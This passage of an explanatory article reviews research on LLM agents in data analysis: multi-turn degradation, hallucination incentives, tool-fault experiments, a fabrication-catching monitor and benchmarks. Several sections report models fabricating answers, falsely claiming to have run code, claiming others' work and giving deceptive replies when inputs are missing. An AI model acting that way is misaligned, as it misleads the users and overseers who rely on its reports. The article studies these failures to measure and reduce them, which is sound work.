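| One piece per turn, then a last message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating all the pieces of the request in a last message recovered about half of the loss. In practice, though, software cannot identify the last message in advance. Repeating the earlier pieces in every message is more realistic, but it recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

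In the fourth row, the last message contained everything the model needed, just as in the second row, yet scores were 14 to 18 points lower. Something in the earlier conversation was still lowering them. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary.

### When users change their minds

In Jay's problem, the user only adds details to a request that stays the same, whereas the sales manager also takes things back. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) covers three kinds of change, in which the user reveals a new condition, revises an old one or switches to a related task. In one of the paper's database conversations, the user switches from asking for a list of customers to asking for a count. The model still has to apply the earlier conditions (women, born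 before 1950, from the district of Sokolov).

The researchers build each conversation backwards from a problem in an existing benchmark. They invent the earlier messages, which include wrong values that the user later corrects and related tasks that the user asks about first. The last message always completes the original problem, so the benchmark's own answer check still works on the last reply.

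In the main test, each kind of change occurs twice, so a conversation has up to seven turns. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on 200 mathematics problems and from 80% to 71% on 100 database queries. All nine models did worse on both, with losses on the database queries ranging from 3 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23 for DeepSeek V3.2. With only 100 queries, a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

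Testing the changes separately shows which of them GPT-5.5 found hardest:

| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71% |

Revealing information, the only kind of change in the 2025 experiment, lowered GPT-5.5's score by only three or four points here. This is a large improvement on the models of early 2025, even allowing for the different tasks and fewer pieces. But on a difficult document-search task, two reveals lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%. Switching lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. In the third message, the manager combines a revision with a switch by bringing back the wholesale customers and asking for a difference instead of averages.

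Extra turns lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the mathematics problems only when they introduced new changes. The model solved 87.0% of the problems after four turns with three changes. It solved 87.5% when the researchers added three turns that only repeated earlier messages, and 82.0% when the three added turns brought new changes.

The model struggles partly because it loses track of the current task. After each turn, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user now wanted. A second model judged 98% of these statements correct in conversations with two reveals, 96% with two revisions, and 82% with two switches.

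They also tried two kinds of reminder with GPT-5.5 on database queries, and both helped. One was a fixed sentence that told the model to list all the conditions that still applied before answering. The other stated the current goal and conditions. In conversations with two switches, the full statement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% the model reached with a single message in a fresh conversation. The full statement is also an idealized remedy, because the simulator has an exact record of what its user wants. A real harness would have to work that out from the conversation, which is where models go wrong.

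Switching on reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.1 in conversations where the request changed. Its accuracy went from 83% to 82% in mathematics and from 64% to 66% on database queries. Training looks more promising. Fewer than 50 training steps on such conversations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 64% to 76% on mathematics problems that changed partway through, without hurting its results on ordinary ones.

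### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

A complete restatement of the request at the end of a conversation works less well than the same text at the start. The cause could be the user's scattered earlier messages or the model's own replies. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments showed that errors planted in a model's earlier answers can lead to new ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's real replies mislead it in the same way.

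They began by repeating the split-instruction experiment with five old and new models. The table gives the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the score for a complete instruction and the score for one piece per turn:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

GPT-5.6 Luna still has a gap, but it is 29% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When Laban's team repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop similarly shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Figures from different experiments are hard to compare, however. GPT-4o's gap in the 2025 study works out at about .28, not .193. Li and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a partly different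 set of Python problems, and they scored only the final reply.

The main experiment starts from a finished conversation. Li and colleagues keep every user message but replace each of the model's replies, except the last, with "Acknowledged". The model then writes a new final reply. In the snowball problem, this would remove the premature "3 hours" from the context but keep all five user messages. If the model's earlier replies don't hurt its performance, the score should not rise.

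Blanking out the models' replies raised the average slightly, from .550 to .577 over 2,973 conversations (an increase of .027, with a 95% confidence interval from .013 to .041). The average gap for the five models is about .19, so this recovered roughly a seventh of it. The models' own replies therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

The replacement also makes the context much shorter, which could explain the improvement. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations in this test, the short version raised scores by .069 and the long version by .068, so the shorter context does not explain the improvement.

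The evidence is weaker for database queries. In the full set, the increase was .036, with an interval from −.007 to .080, which includes zero. In the length-control test, it was .140, with an interval from .020 to .280, but that test included at most 50 database conversations. The models' earlier queries probably did some harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by .223 for calls to software tools and fell by .133 for Python. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by an average of .149 across all tasks. A likely reason Python scores fell is that the earlier replies contain a working program, which the model must now write again from scratch. A data analysis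 agent without its earlier replies could similarly lose its definition of a refund.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them (64%), at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates how often a single reply was to blame, because the researchers chose conversations with poor results and made about six attempts at each, and even at temperature zero a new attempt can succeed by luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Helpful and harmful replies showed no simple pattern by position, so a harness can't just delete the oldest ones.

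### Simulated users, short replies and few tools

No real person took part in any of these conversations. Laban and colleagues checked 200 of theirs by hand and found that the simulator's mistakes put the model at a disadvantage in less than 2%. Even without mistakes, their simulated user differs from a real one. It always supplies every piece of the request eventually and never misunderstands a reply or gives up, so the researchers believe they have underestimated the problem. But a manager who sees an average of 600 dollars instead of 60 will object, and the simulated user never corrects such a mistake. Li and colleagues' replayed users can't react at all, because their messages are fixed. It is unknown which of these differences matters more.

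How much the turns themselves harm performance also varies with the task. Handa and Azad applied the split-instruction method to questions that require several facts. Without access to documents, ten models lost 4.0 points on average, of which 2.5 came from the new wording and 1.5 from spreading the pieces over several turns. With document search, the average relative loss was 11.7%, and for several search methods the new wording accounted for the entire loss.

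Limits on reply length may have made some models look worse. Laban and colleagues capped replies at 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 for the two models that reason before answering, and report that the other models seldom reached the limit. Li and colleagues allowed every model 1,000 tokens, which may leave newer models too little room to reason. Tack and colleagues ran their models at default reasoning settings and still found large losses, so short replies can't fully explain the losses.

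The lack of tools matters more for data analysis. In the split-instruction experiments, the model writes a database query but never sees the result. An agent that ran the faulty stadium query would get an empty table and could try again, but it would get no such warning from a query that still excluded wholesale customers. In a long notebook session, an agent also has to keep track of filters and altered tables as well as messages.

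Tack and colleagues' software-repair task, in which agents can run commands and tests, gives some idea of how access to tools affects results. GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. Three other models scored zero. The researchers report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files, so the zeros reflect that limit as well as how well the models understood the request.

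All three studies also leave out mistakes made along the way. Tack and colleagues score only the last reply, as do Li and colleagues, while Laban and colleagues count a conversation as a success if any attempt is right. Earlier mistakes can still matter, because a manager may already have copied the second answer into a presentation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked every turn of eight-turn programming conversations. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behavior that had been correct earlier. The most effective remedy was to rerun the earlier tests after each change and, if one failed, return to the last working version and retry. This raised the quality of DeepSeek-V3's final programs from 75.8% to 87.9%. In the sales example, a comparable test would check after every message that refunds are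 still excluded and that no order appears twice.

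## Experiments in which data, files or tools are missing

In the conversation experiments, the model eventually received everything it needed. In real work, files go missing, database logins fail, and queries return only part of a table. Researchers recreate these conditions by removing an input or breaking a tool, then check whether the model reports the problem or gives a result anyway.

If the retailer's October file fails to open, the agent has an error message and only eleven of the twelve monthly totals it was asked for, but the model must still write a reply. One likely reply is a full table with a made-up but plausible October figure, because finished sales reports seldom have a blank month. Another is a statement that the October file did not open. Which is more likely depends on how developers trained the model.

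### Why a guess can beat "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented answers to both stages of a chat model's training. Some facts follow no pattern, so the first stage, in which the model learns to continue text, can't teach it the ones it has never seen. A stranger's birthday is one example, and a retailer's October sales are another. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with the easier job of sorting valid answers from invalid ones, and prove that

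error rate ≥ 2 · (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of invalid ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, and is usually small after the first stage of training. A model that would sort 10% of birthday claims wrongly should therefore write wrong birthdays at least about 19% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting. Its title overstates the practical lesson, because a model can also decline to answer, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

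The second stage of training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Under that scoring, guessing earns more on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing October's sales correctly, for example, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average, while admitting that the figure is missing earns 0.

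Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which the question itself should state. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one that is 70% sure expects −0.2.

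The ranking of two small OpenAI models depends on how wrong answers are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, so it declined to answer about half. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

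The argument shows what a score-maximizing test-taker would do, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks caused any particular model's behavior, since developers can reward other things in training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude, because an average that is off by a cent is marked wrong just like one that omits half the revenue. They add that search tools don't remove the incentive, because grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the central claim.

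A bigger limitation for data analysis is that the scoring argument applies only when a model has some reason to doubt its answer. A model has such a reason when it can't read a file, but not when a table has lost half its rows without any warning.

### Questions about images that are not there

OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, so any answer a model gave was fabricated, even if it was correct. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company's reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

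After o3, OpenAI changed the incentives by giving GPT-5 training tasks with missing inputs, disabled tools or impossible demands, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. The improvement fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, although GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they may overstate how reliably GPT-5 admits failure when other kinds of data are missing.

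OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December of that year, gives reason for doubt:

| Share of deceptive replies | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Web browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

The last two columns come from the later document, so comparisons with the first two are rough. When the image was missing, GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time if the prompt had a strict format requirement, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time if the requirement was looser. OpenAI says the model prioritized following the format over declining to answer. That can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1 when the requirement was looser.

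The effect of output format matters for automated pipelines, which often require a single number so that the next program can read it. If a field accepts only a number, the model can't use it to report that a file is missing. Allowing an empty value and a reason would at least let the model follow the format without making up a number.

In some of the coding tasks, the request did not match the existing program, and GPT-5.2 tended to build the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model tried to do the work and did not falsely claim success.

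### Claims to have run code

A model can also describe work it never did. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in April 2025 that o3 had claimed to run code when it had not. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks it hadn't. For an analyst, such a claim is worse than a bare guess, because an analyst who is told that the model ran a check has a reason to skip it.

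An agent can produce a false report of this kind by never calling the tool, by calling it and ignoring the result, or by making up an output. A score for final answers does not distinguish these failures, so *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) labels them separately in 1,000 tasks from fields such as finance and medicine. The tasks that need a tool have answers that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as an arbitrary value in a database.

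OpenAI's reported deception rates in ordinary use have mostly fallen since o3. The company counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes false claims about what tools ran or returned, invented facts and overconfidence. OpenAI estimated that 4.8% of o3's replies in a large set of realistic ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. In the December update, the rates were 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of the four models in ordinary use, but its rate on missing images with strict formats was about as high as o3's. An average over all conversations is little guide to how models handle missing images, because most users attach the image they ask about.

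In 2026 OpenAI began to estimate these rates by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations and labeling the result automatically (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others lower. Invented facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. In a separate test on the company's own coding sessions, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own, though nearly all the misbehavior in that test was of low severity.

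OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as better at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. That ability would help when a file is missing, but the claim comes from a product description, not a measurement.

Agents with code tools leave a log, so a reader can now check whether they ran what they claim to have run. Reviewers of complete analyses found that reports mostly matched the logs, but agents have invented figures in IDA-Bench, a benchmark of long sessions.

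### Breaking tools on purpose

A missing image is an extreme case because the model receives nothing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a wider range of faults on work closer to data analysis. They wrote 30 tasks, for which the minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven. The tools let an agent read files, query databases, fetch data from a web server, run simple commands and calculate.

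Each run starts in a fresh folder with real files and databases. The agent works normally until it makes a particular call, and then the test software injects one of nine faults. Three are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing them. The other six persist, so the agent must either find another route to the answer or report that the data is unavailable. The researchers built an alternative route into every task.

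Four agents attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, which gave 525 runs per agent and 2,100 in all. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known result:

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
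| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Honest failure" is a generous label, since it also covers runs that ended without any answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 succeeded about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

Kaynar and colleagues call an answer fabricated if it states any wrong or unsupported value as fact, so the term covers more than invented figures. In one task, a read of a revenue table returned only half the rows. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the reported figure was about 34% too low.

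The agent correctly added the amounts it had to get $32,000, but no computation supported the phrase "across all rows". Knowing that half the rows were missing would not have been enough to correct the total. Doubling it gives $64,000, which is too high because the missing rows contained smaller amounts.

The paper gives no error rates for the runs without faults, so some of the wrong answers may have had other causes. Comparisons between the faults are more informative.

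### Why half a table misleads more than a locked file

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command fails | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
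| File not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable agent overall, fabricated answers in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

The 38.3% fabrication rate, about 124 of 324 runs, probably understates the danger because not every run had damaged data. In 17 runs the agent never made the call that would trigger the fault, and in 84 others the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all 124 fabrications occurred in the remaining 223 runs, the rate would be about 56%.

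Different faults affected different tasks, so the table alone can't establish a cause. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the same call failed in the same task and only the returned content changed. The agents fabricated 35.2% of answers when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a refusal, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, fell only from 37% to 33%.

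Partial data is harder for an agent to detect than a refused request. If a database returns only half of a revenue table, the query still succeeds, the columns have the right names and the total is plausible. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts damaged data as valid at first contact and builds on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where partial or malformed data reached an agent, it repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer.

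Among runs with lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers only 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This is evidence against the idea that agents invent answers under pressure after many failed attempts. It does not show that retrying prevents fabrication, because runs with partial data contain no visible failure to retry and so are counted in the second group. When the fault was a refusal, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

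When the agents did not write out their reasoning before each action, they were correct just as often, but the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Some runs that would have ended in an honest failure ended in a false answer instead. With partial data, the fabrication rate rose from 38% to 52%, so written reasoning evidently gives an agent some chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

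The other change was an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. It lowered the fabrication rate from 15% to 6% when the agent lacked permission, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction works when the agent can see that something is missing, as Kalai and colleagues' account would suggest, but it can't help an agent that believes it has the whole table.

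Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model 3.8%, and they conclude that the fault matters more. Together the two explain only about a tenth of the variation, and a different choice of four models could reverse their order.

The permission fault also depends on the experiment's rule that agents could not change file permissions. When the researchers lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's reached only 4.2%. However, few companies would want an agent to unlock every file it cannot open, since many files are restricted for good reason.

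None of the four agents was among the strongest models of late 2026, but faults also make better models less successful. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that introduces faults such as a cache that returns yesterday's prices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, completed 77% of tasks under normal conditions and 42% with faults. Because these are success rates, the 35-point drop may include tasks where the model admitted it had failed as well as tasks where it gave a false answer.

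Agents can also reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that after a fault, later tool calls may reveal the true state of the data in time, too late or never. An agent that reports $32,000 after seeing the correct row count has ignored evidence, but another agent may report the same figure without ever having had that evidence. Retraining the model to heed contradictions could help the first agent, while the second needs a tool that supplies the count.

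### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch false answers with a monitor. It combines a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks in ordinary code. Once a tool has returned an error, Sonnet reviews the agent's work after every step and can send it advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor goes through up to four checks:

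1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there (unless the recalculation has confirmed the value).
3. If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
4. Sonnet checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

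If the monitor objects, the agent can revise its answer once. An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so the second model was little better than chance at deciding which answers to reject.

The finished monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Success rates rose most for the two Llama agents, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Since Sonnet is stronger than any of the four agents, part of the gain may come from its advice during the tasks rather than from the final checks.

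The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku's fabrications fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The recalculation was sometimes based on a wrong interpretation of the task, for instance when the answer was a converted total, and the monitor then flagged a correct result as wrong.

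With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrications much less, from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check it did not reduce them at all. In 224 of 324 runs the monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and a shortened table doesn't cause one. Even if it had acted, its recalculation would have confirmed the $32,000, since the rows the agent received add up to that amount.

A check can catch that error only if it uses information from outside the damaged result. For example, the database could count the rows, and software could compare that count with the number the agent received. For the retailer, the check could use a list of how many orders each store sent each month. Requesting the data again might also help, but agents repeated the call in only 55 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, too few for Kaynar and colleagues to tell whether it does.

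## Benchmarks of single questions with known answers

Most benchmarks for data-analysis agents leave the tools intact and compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. One of the first was *InfiAgent-DABench*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (January 2024), with 257 questions about 52 data files. One question supplies a passenger list and asks for the correlation between family size and fare, to two decimal places (0.21). GPT-4 scored 79%, the best of 34 models, and GPT-3.5 scored 61%. *DSGym*, by Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on a cleaned version of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 91.7% right, GPT-5.1 89.5% and the much older GPT-4o 92.3%. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish good agents from better ones.

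*Data Interpreter* (2024) reported a still higher score, 94.9%, using GPT-4o in its own harness, and attributed a 19-point gain to the harness. *DatawiseAgent* (2025) reran that harness with GPT-4o and got only 76% to 80%, about what GPT-4o had scored without the harness.

### Questions from a payments company

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test based on the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. The agent receives a table of more than 100,000 anonymized payments, a file of fee rules and a manual that explains them. Of the 450 questions, 72 are easy and mostly require one data file. For the other 378, the agent must combine several sources, for example to work out how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to another business category.

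In the results that Egg and colleagues published in June 2025, models did well on the easy questions and very badly on the hard ones:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 6.1% |

Agents often started calculating before they had read the part of the manual that defines the terms. They could usually apply a formula stated outright in the manual, but they missed rules that can only be worked out by combining several passages. Some failures had little to do with analysis, such as answering with a sentence instead of a number or rounding incorrectly. Egg and colleagues did not tune their prompts to each model and regard the scores as a lower bound. A few reasoning models scored close to zero until they were given a different prompt.

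The 378 hard questions are variations on 23 core questions. Egg and colleagues changed details such as the month or the merchant to make about 16 versions of each. This guards against lucky guesses, but misreading one fee rule can make an agent fail about 16 questions. o4-mini's score of 14.6% amounts to 55 correct answers, about as many as an agent would get by answering every version of three or four core questions correctly and failing the rest.

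Scores have risen since. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 37% of the hard questions correctly, GPT-5 28% and GPT-5.1 only 13%, even at a high reasoning setting. Google's agent DS-STAR reached 45.2%, according to *Data Analysis* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, and sysdesign-wiki's *DABStep* lists it in first place on September 18, 2025. That score is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. NVIDIA has since tried an agent with reusable functions on the same questions. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* stopped accepting new entries for validation in 2026, ahead of a second version of the benchmark. Teams can still post scores, but Adyen no longer checks how they got them.

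A high score may also reflect familiarity with Adyen's data. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 2,000 worked analyses generated from the data files of DABstep and one other benchmark. Its score on the hard questions rose from 3% to 33%, higher than GPT-5's. It also improved from 64% to about 86% on the cleaned InfiAgent-DABench questions, which supplied none of the training data, so some of what it learned was general. Still, an agent that has memorized one company's fee rules may do much worse at a company with different rules.

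### Messy data in several databases

The files in these two benchmarks are fairly tidy. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents and found that the companies' data was messier. Related tables sat in different database systems, the same customer or product had different identifiers in different tables, and important facts appeared only in free text. The paper's Data Agent Benchmark, designed to reproduce these conditions, has 104 questions about 17 datasets.

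Companies don't publish their own data, so Ma and colleagues took public datasets and damaged them. They calculated the reference answers from the data as it was before the damage. These are some of the changes they made:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Mismatched identifiers | The same book is bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another |
| Misprints like those from a scanner | 0 becomes O, 1 becomes I, 5 becomes S |
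| Amounts in many formats | 1500000, 1.5M, "one million five hundred thousand dollars" |
| Columns turned into prose | A book's publisher and publication date appear only in a sentence about the book |

The misprints show how such damage leads to silent errors. Each character that has a lookalike has about a 10% chance of being misprinted, independently in each table. If a contract number has five such characters, the chance that both copies are intact is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An exact join would lose most of the contracts without an error message, and the rest would still add up to a plausible total.

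Finally, Ma and colleagues spread each dataset's tables over at least two databases. They tested three models, each in a different harness, and ran every question five times:

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Cost of 520 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A simple loop with four tools | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 48% | $705 |

Because the harnesses differ, the table compares three combinations of model and harness, not three models. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which the table's scores don't show. GPT-5.5 was right every time on questions about stock indexes and local businesses, but 18% of the time on questions about software vulnerabilities. No agent ever answered a question about patents correctly.

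In the main test, the agents also received hints about how the data had been damaged. Without the hints, GPT-5.5 scored 58%, Claude 50% and Gemini 48%, so the hints made little difference on average. However, they helped in some cases and hurt in others. On a dataset of government contracts, agents without hints never discovered the misprints, did less checking and gave wrong answers. On a question about customer records, the agents had a hint that applied to other questions, and one agent abandoned a correct answer because of it.

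### Averaging averages

To find out why agents fail, Ma and colleagues read 30 failed runs, defined the types of failure, and had GPT-5 classify 196 failed runs by type. Among the runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had a sound plan but faulty code, 31% had a plan that could not have worked, and 11% used the wrong table or column. In the remaining 1%, the agent did not attempt the task.

One of the faulty plans concerned book reviews. The question asks which decade's books have the highest average rating, and the agent averaged the reviews of each book and then averaged the books. Suppose that a decade has two books, one with a single review of 5 and one with nine reviews of 3:

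average of the two books' averages = (5 + 3) / 2 = 4.0

average of all ten reviews = (5 + 9 × 3) / 10 = 3.2

The first method gives one reader's high rating as much weight as nine readers' middling ratings combined. If another decade averages 3.5 by both methods, it ranks below this one under the first method but above it under the second, so the mistake changes the answer. The error is silent, as it would be if the sales agent averaged its twelve monthly averages.

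However, the agent's method of giving each book equal weight can be reasonable for someone who wants to know how good a typical book of the decade is. The reference answer is based on a different reading of "average rating", so an agent that uses this method is marked wrong.

Ma and colleagues calculate their overall scores by averaging the question scores within each dataset and then averaging across the 17 datasets. They do this so that large datasets don't dominate, and a dataset with 2 questions counts as much as one with 13. If every question counted equally, the scores would be about 55% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Claude and 48% for Gemini, putting Claude ahead of Gemini instead of behind it.

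### A search for MALE that finds FEMALE

Many of the coding errors happened when agents extracted facts from text. The agents nearly always did this with a search pattern, a short formula that describes the characters to look for. In a dataset of cancer patients, one agent searched for the letters MALE, which also occur in FEMALE, so its program labeled women as men.

Suppose the records cover 40 men, 10 of whom carry a mutation, and 60 women, 30 of whom carry it. The correct rate for men is 10/40, or 25%. The faulty program counts all 100 patients as men and reports 40/100, or 40%. It runs without an error, and a reader who doesn't know the true rate has no reason to doubt the 40%. Comparing the counts of men and women would reveal the mistake, because 100 men and 60 women can't add up to 100 patients. Telling the program to match whole words would fix it.

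In another run, a pattern meant to find a book's year of publication matched part of its ISBN instead. Every agent failed the patent questions because dates in the records took too many forms, including "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". A language model can easily read either one, but the agents wrote patterns to process the records in bulk, and no pattern covered all the forms. Only Claude used a language model to extract facts, and only on a dataset of news articles. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, such as a date reader.

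Notes on a talk by Shankar, in hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, also report that agents often kept to their initial plan after the data had contradicted it. For instance, an agent may see only one date format in the first ten records it checks, then fail to revise its pattern when it finds other formats.

The exact percentages for each type of failure are uncertain. One of the researchers classified 30 runs by hand and agreed with GPT-5 completely on 20 and partly on 3. A newer model, GPT-5.4, put faulty code at 44% and faulty plans at 42%, so it is unclear which is more common. Choosing the wrong data was much rarer in the classifications by both models and the researcher.

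### Why five attempts reach only 70%

If GPT-5.5 had the same 57% chance on every question and each run were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in five runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.57)⁵ = 1 − 0.43⁵ ≈ 98.5%

The measured pass@5 was 70%, so GPT-5.5 failed the other 30% of the questions in all five runs (counting each dataset equally, as the benchmark does). Since 43% of all runs failed, these questions account for 30/43, or about 70%, of the failures. On the questions it got right at least once, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 57/70, or about 81%, of its runs.

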